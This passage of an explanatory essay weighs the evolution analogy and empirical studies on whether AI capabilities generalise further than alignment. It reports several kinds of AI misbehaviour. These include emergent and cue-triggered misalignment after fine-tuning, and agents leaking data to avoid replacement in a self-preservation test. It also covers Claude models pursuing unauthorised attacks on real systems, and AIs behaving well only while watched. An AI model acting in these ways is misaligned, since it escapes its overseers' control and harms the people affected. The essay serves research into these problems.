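Boudry and Friederich write in *The Selfish Machine?* that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, though much of that is cattle. Cannell argues that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we should find the ruins of intelligent species that died out. *The evolution argument sucks* (2026) argues that a stronger reproductive drive in the distant past might have left fewer people alive today, because people's other interests eventually allowed far more children to survive.

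Cannell and Soares largely agree about how people behave now, though Cannell suggests that some people, such as nobles obsessed with their bloodlines, consciously pursued something like genetic fitness. The main dispute is about whether to measure evolutionary success for individuals or for the species, and whether to count copies of genes or their share of the population. Cannell's critics point out that selection favours genes that increase their share, even if total numbers fall.

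Suppose that carriers of a certain gene always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but that the gene harms the whole population as it spreads. Before it appears, each organism leaves 1.2 offspring. By the time every organism carries it, the harm has cut this by 0.4, and each leaves

(1.2 − 0.4) × 1.1 = 0.88

The gene takes over the population, which then shrinks by 12% per generation until it dies out. The gene succeeded completely as measured by its share of the population, yet no copies of it remain. Milder cases occur in nature. Bushes that evolve trunks overshadow and replace their neighbours, but once they are all trees, they shade one another and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

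In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, Katja Grace uses a still broader measure of success. She argues that selection favours whatever tends to exist, whether or not it is made of genes, and that humanity may do extremely well by this standard if it spreads to other galaxies. The usual reply is that survival and expansion help with almost any goal, so people would seek them whatever they cared about. Grace's point is therefore weak reassurance about AI, because an AI that took over the world for its own purposes would also do very well by her standard.

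Grace and Soares also agree on the present facts but extrapolate differently from the history of selection. If people one day replace their DNA with a more durable material, humanity will have succeeded by Grace's standard but failed by one based on genes. We can't tell from history which standard is correct, because every successful organism so far has met both.

### Did selection have a target?

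Kaj Sotala makes a more basic objection in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* (2023). He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and was never what selection optimised for. His example is a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder has 100 moths, which carry 120 copies of a pale version of a gene and 80 copies of a dark version. All 36 moths with two pale copies get to breed, along with 36 of the 48 with one of each and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies, the fitness of each version is

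pale: (36 × 100 + 36 × 50) / 120 = 45

dark: (36 × 50 + 8 × 100) / 80 = 32.5

The breeder wanted pale moths, and the difference in fitness only measures how strongly this preference favoured the pale version. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four definitions of fitness and likewise argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each, so biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

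The traits that selection favours also change. Dark moths became common in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones returned after the air cleared. Sotala therefore compares training an AI to care about people with selection for a particular drive, such as the drive to care for children. People still have that drive. In a 2022 study he cites, only 22% of people had no children and did not want any.

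He also doubts that contraception broke a previously reliable link. Foragers have long limited family size by other means. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because limiting births can raise the number of children who survive. If a mother on the move can carry only one small child, two might each have a 30% chance of surviving, for an average of 0.6 survivors, while one alone might have an 80% chance, for an average of 0.8. Couples in rich countries who stop at one child could feed a second, so although the desire to limit families may be old, its effect on fitness has changed.

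One reader also objected to the moth example, arguing that survival and reproduction describe what selection favours better than any list of colours does. In the wild, birds eat the moths they can see, so the colour that spreads is the one that helps moths survive and reproduce. Sotala and this reader both accept the equations, so they disagree mostly about wording.

Sotala then conceded a weaker form of the analogy. Drives can persist after their consequences have changed, so an AI that does what its developers intend in one setting might not do so in another. He still rejects the stronger claim that human history gives good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become almost unrecognisable. The two sides disagree here on the factual question of how far human behaviour has moved. Sotala gives more weight to most people's continuing wish for children, while his critic gives more weight to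 falling birth rates.

### The story of Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and offers a replacement. In his story, a minor goddess called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them brains that learn during life, and rewards to guide the learning, such as pain when they are injured and pleasure when they eat something sweet. She tests her design in the Africa of the time, makes some adjustments, leaves, and returns in 2025.

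Ev stands for AI developers, a person's lifetime of learning stands for AI training, and the 100,000 years stand for a period in which AI works things out without people approving each step. Much of what Ev finds surprises her. People care about the position of Jupiter and the details of their tattoos, take drugs to change the appetite and attention she gave them, and explore imaginary landscapes in video games while sitting indoors.

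Many of the new pursuits satisfy Ev's drives more directly than the old ones did. Ice cream is sweeter than fruit, and fentanyl bypasses almost everything that pleasure used to depend on. Byrnes notes that individuals often refuse such things, as most people refuse cocaine, but he thinks cultures tend to drift towards them as technology improves. He worries that people will drift from friendship to artificial companions in the same way. An AI with humanlike social instincts might also drift towards more direct ways of satisfying them.

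The story avoids Sotala's objection, because Ev has a purpose even if natural selection doesn't. It also avoids much of Pope's objection. Ev doesn't run billions of steps of learning and then throw the results away, so her surprise doesn't depend on that inefficiency. Byrnes adds that her surprise isn't a one-off effect of the start of science, since he expects her to be even more shocked after another 100,000 years.

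Pope also objects that ancient and modern people are separate training runs, whereas the worry about AI is that a single trained system will behave differently in a new situation. Each child, he argues, learns from the beginning, and one who grows up with ice cream comes to like it because eating it is rewarding. This objection has little force against an AI that keeps learning as it works, which is the kind Byrnes has in mind, but it still applies to a model whose internal numbers stay fixed after release.

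The story does not rebut Cannell and Grace's arguments. Whether Ev should be pleased with modern humanity depends on exactly what she wanted, which Byrnes leaves to readers because she is fictional. He concludes only that AI developers may be surprised in the same way, and that some of the surprises may be unpleasant.

Ev was also absent throughout and had only crude drives to work with. Developers can test their systems, inspect their internals and supervise them. Byrnes considers this an important difference, but he doubts that testing before release can give much confidence. He says he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and still has no idea what humanity will be like in the distant future.

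### How much one case can support

*Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* states the modest version of the lesson from evolution, that a trained system won't necessarily want what its training rewarded. One example is enough to prove this, and every animal is one, since hardly any of them could even understand genetic fitness. An essay on Read the Sequences, a site that hosts Yudkowsky's writing, gives the example of taste buds, which suited people who sometimes nearly starved but lead people today to cheap chocolate.

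Biologists call this kind of problem evolutionary mismatch. As Morris defines it in *Be fruitful and multiply*, it can affect any organism whose environment changes. So there are many cases of old drives misfiring in new conditions, and they support the modest lesson. But in most of them, the animal's abilities stayed the same. Humans are the only example of a species whose abilities grew enormously while its goals failed to keep up.

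One example says little about how often this happens, and the dispute over scoring makes it say even less. Suppose that you consider two hypotheses equally likely. On the first, a leap in ability leaves goals behind 90% of the time, and on the second, 20% of the time. If you agree with Soares that it happened to humans, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%

If you agree with Cannell that it didn't, the probability falls to

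0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

The same history supports opposite conclusions, and both calculations assume that AI training resembles evolution closely enough for the same odds to apply.

Human survival is also weaker evidence for Cannell's view than it seems, because even if most intelligent species died out, only the survivors would be around to discuss it. Cannell acknowledges this and relies on the absence of ruins from other intelligent species, but that absence could mean that such species hardly ever evolve.

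### Selection and gradient descent

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates which small changes to a network's internal numbers would reduce its error, and makes them. Natural selection keeps the variants that happen to reproduce, without calculating which changes would help. *Genes did misalignment first* cites conditions under which the two methods would give the same results, and *The Standard Analogy* includes a defence of the view that their differences don't affect the lesson drawn from evolution. But at least three of the differences seem to matter.

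One is what the process changes. Selection acts on genes, which contain far too little information to specify a brain in detail. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, and a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections:

6,000,000,000 / 100,000,000,000,000 = 0.00006 bits per connection

Genes can build a detector for sugar, but they could not easily make someone want something as abstract as genetic fitness, which nobody had thought of for most of human history. Gradient descent changes a network's connections directly, and a language model has usually learned what people mean by "helpful" before anyone trains it to be helpful. This makes a gap as wide as the one between human goals and genetic fitness less likely, though it doesn't solve the problem that two different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training.

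The frequency of correction differs even more. A whole human life gives selection very little information, roughly how many children and other relatives survived. Pretraining checks a language model's predictions against trillions of tokens. Selection does still correct people who have few children. Suppose that 1% of a population has three children per woman, the rest has 1.5, and children take after their parents. The ratio between the groups doubles every generation, so the larger families make up

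128 / (128 + 99) ≈ 56%

of the population after seven generations, or about 200 years. The contraceptive pill is less than 70 years old. Technology has changed human life faster than selection can respond, while developers can retrain a model in weeks. But they have to notice that something is wrong, and an AI that makes discoveries quickly could change its own circumstances faster than they retrain it.

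When people began to satisfy their drives in ways that didn't spread their genes, nobody was overseeing human evolution to adjust those drives. AI developers can see bad behaviour in a test and change the training before release. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, therefore compares training to animal breeding. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that AI developers play the role of natural selection rather than that of an engineer. Each comparison is partly right, because developers can't write goals directly into a network, but they do choose what to reward and can change that choice.

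Dog breeding is the more encouraging comparison, since people have bred dogs for friendliness and most dogs are friendly. However, a capable AI, unlike a dog, might understand what it was being selected for, and it could then behave well for as long as it expected the selection to continue.

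## How far does trained good behaviour carry into new situations?

Human evolution is a single, disputed case of abilities generalising further than goals, but with AI, researchers can create small cases and repeat them. The clearest comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent still got past the monsters and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

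In goal misgeneralisation, a system stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralisation, in which the system becomes incompetent. Improving a system's skills usually fixes incompetence, but an agent with the wrong goal will pursue it more efficiently as it gets better at predicting the results of its actions.

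### Two goals with the same score

The agent earned points only for reaching the coin, which was worth 10. In every training level, an agent aiming for the coin would have taken the same route and earned the same reward as one aiming to go right, so training could produce either. Going right is probably easier to learn, because the agent doesn't need to recognise a coin.

Training on more levels of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin about 59% of the time. A baseline agent did so 55.5% of the time, since it is easy to run into the coin by accident. The researchers think the small difference may come only from the trained agent being better at staying alive.

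A few levels of a different kind help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Suppose that an agent which ignores the coin still runs into it in 55% of those levels. It then misses the reward in only

0.02 × 0.45 = 0.9%

of all training levels, so a very small disadvantage can change which goal an agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere.

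This is encouraging for developers who know which two goals coincide in their training data, but often they won't know. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape mattered, so the researchers had to test the agent to find out which it would follow. In another game, the agent earned points only by opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests.

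These agents were small networks trained only on a game. A language model starts its later training having already learned a great deal about good behaviour, but also about bad behaviour.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis and offering dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they found it most strongly in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They didn't find it after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The flaws therefore mattered less than what they implied about whoever wrote the code.

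The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the original study found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions that they had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, asking the models to complete 240 unfinished sentences. Another language model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the scores were after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

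| Model | Parameters | Fall in score, first run | Fall in score, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (could be chance) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (could be chance) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (could be chance) | 1.00 |

GPT-4o's score fell by 2.38 points. Only two of the open models became misaligned in both runs, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the fall in score was 0.67, but the link is uncertain because the sample has so few very large models. Large models may spread bad behaviour further because they generalise more from each example, which also makes them more useful.

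The models often learned the task well before they became misaligned. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired at least 93% of the skill of writing insecure code in both runs, and its other behaviour had not measurably changed. Stopping training there would have avoided the problem. Training on reckless medical advice did more damage, making all 12 models in that experiment misaligned early in training, partly because medical advice overlaps with a test about harming people. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to unrelated questions 26.8% of the time after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice.

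### Why would it spread?

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, attribute the effect to characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern that they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. They also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers. It became misaligned too, and sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it had a "bad boy persona". Because a reward is only a single number, the training more likely brought out a character the model had already learned than taught it a new one.

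Owain Evans, one of the discoverers of emergent misalignment, explained in a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi why a model might not learn just the narrow habit. Someone who sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest would be a very strange person, and hardly any such people appear in the pretraining data. Suppose that a model treats a generally malicious character as 20 times as likely as this strange one. Both would write the insecure code, so the training examples don't distinguish between them, and the malicious character ends up with a probability of

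20 / (20 + 1) ≈ 95%

This leaves out other possible authors, such as a careless programmer, and Evans says that nobody has a full explanation.

Most of GPT-4o's answers were still normal, whereas a model that had simply become malicious should have behaved badly almost everywhere. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) therefore reject the idea that the model's character changed completely. They measured how close 822 questions were to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions further from the data produced less misbehaviour, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models they had only told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Changing the format of the training data, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

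The correlation overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 questions. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts which questions the model will answer badly afterwards. Distance helps explain where a model misbehaves, but it explains less well why training on insecure code produces malice instead of more bad code. Both accounts could be right if the model adopts a bad character mainly in situations that resemble its training.

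Some of the reported misalignment may have little to do with bad training data. In *Position* (2026), 4.5% to 5.9% of coherent answers counted as misaligned after fine-tuning on odd but harmless preferences. Some studies found similar rates after training on harmful data, so rates this low are weak evidence that a model has learned malice, much weaker than rates of 27% to 35%.

### Cures that hide the problem

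Wang and colleagues report that about 200 good examples completely removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found almost immediate realignment at first, but traced most of it to differences in response length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

A model can also pass the usual tests and misbehave elsewhere. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

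After training on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when the prompt asked for the answer inside a code template, the rate was 25.0%, and still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. In another experiment, some misalignment remained after 10,000 examples of good behaviour. These models had learned to behave well in some contexts and badly in others, so a test without the right cue would have missed the bad behaviour.

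### Does good behaviour spread too?

Evans expects narrow training in ethical behaviour to spread in much the same way. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) report some evidence for this in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They fine-tuned a small model (7 billion parameters) with no safety training on 500 helpful answers and 500 safe ones. The safe answers all dealt with one kind of harm, either harassment or illegal acts. The model became safer on a broad test, including in categories that the researchers had removed from the training data. This is fairly near transfer, because declining to help with a weapon is a lot like declining to help with harassment.

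OpenAI tested whether good behaviour transfers much further. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations from 12 domains. The reward favoured 15 traits, such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. Compared with a model given the same amount of training on the usual data, the new model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

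In a stricter experiment, the 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and the average change was 11.3 points.

| Test (higher is better) | Usual training | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
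| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 (could be chance) |

The largest gain in the table is in programming, which is far from medicine, although a score of 0.400 means the model still cheats a great deal. Extra practice with thoughtful conversations doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers kept the conversations from all 12 domains but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant gains on the tests they checked.

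The model trained on all 12 domains also became more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when neither model refused. A more important limitation is that the average gain was only 3.6 points on the 16 tests that used real usage data. The model may have partly learned to recognise artificial tests, or ordinary conversations may leave less room for improvement.

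### Teaching with documents

Developers can also try to influence behaviour earlier, by training a model on documents about well-behaved AI. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini. After pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which fictional AIs chose the right action. A second copy trained on the same number of documents in which the AIs chose the wrong action, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

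On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations, the copy that had read about good AIs did best and the copy that had read about bad AIs did worst, as expected. In conversations, these two mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On one conversation test, the copy that had read about bad AIs behaved better than the one that had read about good AIs. When the copies acted as agents, the average scores of all three were statistically indistinguishable. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment problems more noticeable to the model, and that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

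Documents worked much better when they explained the behaviour that later training demonstrated. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, gave two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model different documents about why an AI might prefer certain cheeses. The reason was affordability in one set and American culture in the other. The researchers then trained both copies on the same examples of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. As in CoinRun, the examples fitted more than one goal, but here the documents determined which one the model learned.

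The group then tried the method on a more serious problem. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking data. The documents explained why an AI should accept being replaced, and the later training used short conversations.

| Model | No alignment training | Conversations with written reasoning | Documents and conversations |
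|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The figures are rates of harmful behaviour. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result. However, with many more conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. The test was also only partly new to the models. Its format, with tools and long emails, was unfamiliar, but the documents dealt directly with self-preservation, which the test measured.

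### Why the results differ

The order of training probably explains much of the difference between the results of the two document studies. OpenAI's model was trained on documents about other AIs and then went through a lot of reinforcement learning that didn't reward good behaviour. The models in *Model Spec Midtraining* went straight from the documents to examples of the behaviour, and the researchers tested them without further reinforcement learning in mathematics or coding. The effect might have lasted longer in OpenAI's model if OpenAI had added such examples, and it might have faded in the other models if they had gone through OpenAI's later training.

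Jagadeesh and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding good behaviour during the same reinforcement learning that taught other skills. Their model also learned from its own answers. In Huan and colleagues' experiments with mathematics, that kind of training carried over to other tasks much better than imitation did.

The meaning of "new situation" also varies. Admitting that a medical study may not exist and admitting that a program doesn't work involve different subjects, but both require honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their training and tests may share such traits, and think this probably explains the transfer. Good behaviour would then spread as skills seem to, through parts that several tasks share.

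Models' scores seem to have less in common across tests of conduct than across tests of skill. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on 33 alignment tests had an average correlation of 0.107, and the largest component explained 28% of the variance. For capability benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73, and the largest component explained about half the variance. So a model that is better than others at coding is probably better at law too, but a model that cheats less may not flatter users less. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's models resemble one another more than models from many companies and years do.

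Evans also points out that good behaviour has to meet a much higher standard, because there are many ways to be misaligned and developers want one very specific kind of alignment almost all the time. If a billion people use a chatbot each month and one in a thousand encounters seriously misaligned behaviour, that is a million people. A 9-point gain on alignment tests is large for an experiment but falls far short of that standard.

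### Behaviour outside the laboratory

Leading models have also behaved badly in situations their developers didn't plan. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

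Anthropic found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

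This looks a lot like goal misgeneralisation. In a properly isolated exercise, a model can attack anything it can reach without harming anyone, so completing the task and behaving acceptably usually go together. On the real internet, completing the task can mean harming people, and the models' skill carried over better than their restraint. But Anthropic found no single cause in the training, and the models had run without some of the safeguards Anthropic adds to released products.

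In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This suggests that conduct does not always get worse as models advance. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the situation was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic also found that more alignment training during reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

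The incidents don't show how often the model misbehaves. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious, but in most of those records the model probably had no similar opportunity to misbehave.

Even a test that gave every model the same opportunities could be misleading, because a more skilled model can get a better conduct score just by getting stuck less often. A model that solves 98% of its tasks honestly and cheats on 40% of the rest cheats in only 0.8% of runs. Its cheating rate could rise sharply on harder tasks.

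### Why these results don't settle the comparison

Skill and good conduct have no common scale, so none of these studies shows which generalises further. Suppose a model moves to an unfamiliar job, where its success rate falls from 80% to 60% and its rate of acceptable behaviour falls from 99% to 97%. Skill has fallen by 20 percentage points and conduct by only 2, so skill has generalised worse by this measure. But the odds of success have fallen by a factor of 2.7 (from 4 to 1.5) and the odds of acceptable behaviour by a factor of 3.1 (from 99 to about 32), so conduct has generalised worse if we compare odds.

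Capability tests usually change the subject or difficulty of a task, while alignment tests often add a temptation or a conflict. So comparing a model's score in an unfamiliar field with its behaviour under threat of replacement reveals little about either kind of generalisation. A model can also look well behaved because it is too incompetent to do harm.

Even the best experiments don't directly compare how well skill and good conduct carry into new situations. Langosco and colleagues counted failures of skill on levels like those in training, but failures of goal on levels where the coin had been moved. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured both conduct and skill in the same models, and found that after extra training, scores rose by 4.7 points on a test of graduate-level science and by 7.1 on one of software engineering. This is good evidence that conduct can improve without a loss of skill.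 But it shows the effect of extra training, not how much skill and conduct each decline in an unfamiliar situation.

### A fair test

A fair test would score both skill and conduct in the same model, before and after the same change of situation. For example, researchers could train a model to keep the accounts of a simulated shop, with equal amounts of training in getting the figures right and in reporting its own mistakes. They would score both in the shop, then score both again in a hospital's supply office without further training. Some tasks would include a mistake that the model could easily hide.

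The accounts could be right or wrong and the model honest or dishonest, so each task would then have one of four results. If capabilities generalise further than alignment, the share of competent but dishonest work should grow as the setting becomes less familiar. If both generalise equally badly, there should be more incompetent work as well.

To put skill and conduct on a similar scale, the researchers would need two more copies of the model, one with neither kind of training and one with both kinds in the hospital itself. They could then calculate

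share carried over = (shop-trained − untrained) / (hospital-trained − untrained)

with all three scores measured in the hospital. Suppose that the skill scores are 65 for the shop-trained copy, 20 for the untrained one and 80 for the hospital-trained one, and that the conduct scores are 68, 50 and 90. The shares are

skill: (65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 75%

conduct: (68 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 45%

so skill would have carried over further. The result would still depend on which skill and which kind of conduct the researchers chose, so they would have to repeat the test with several of each. They would also need realistic tasks, so that the model couldn't easily recognise a test, and some hospital tasks with reminders of the shop, because Dubiński and colleagues found that such cues can change a model's behaviour completely.

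Soares predicts what will happen as AI becomes more capable, so the most informative test would repeat all this on increasingly capable models. It would support him if the gap widened from one model to the next and count against him if it did not, at least for the kinds of situation that researchers can safely build.
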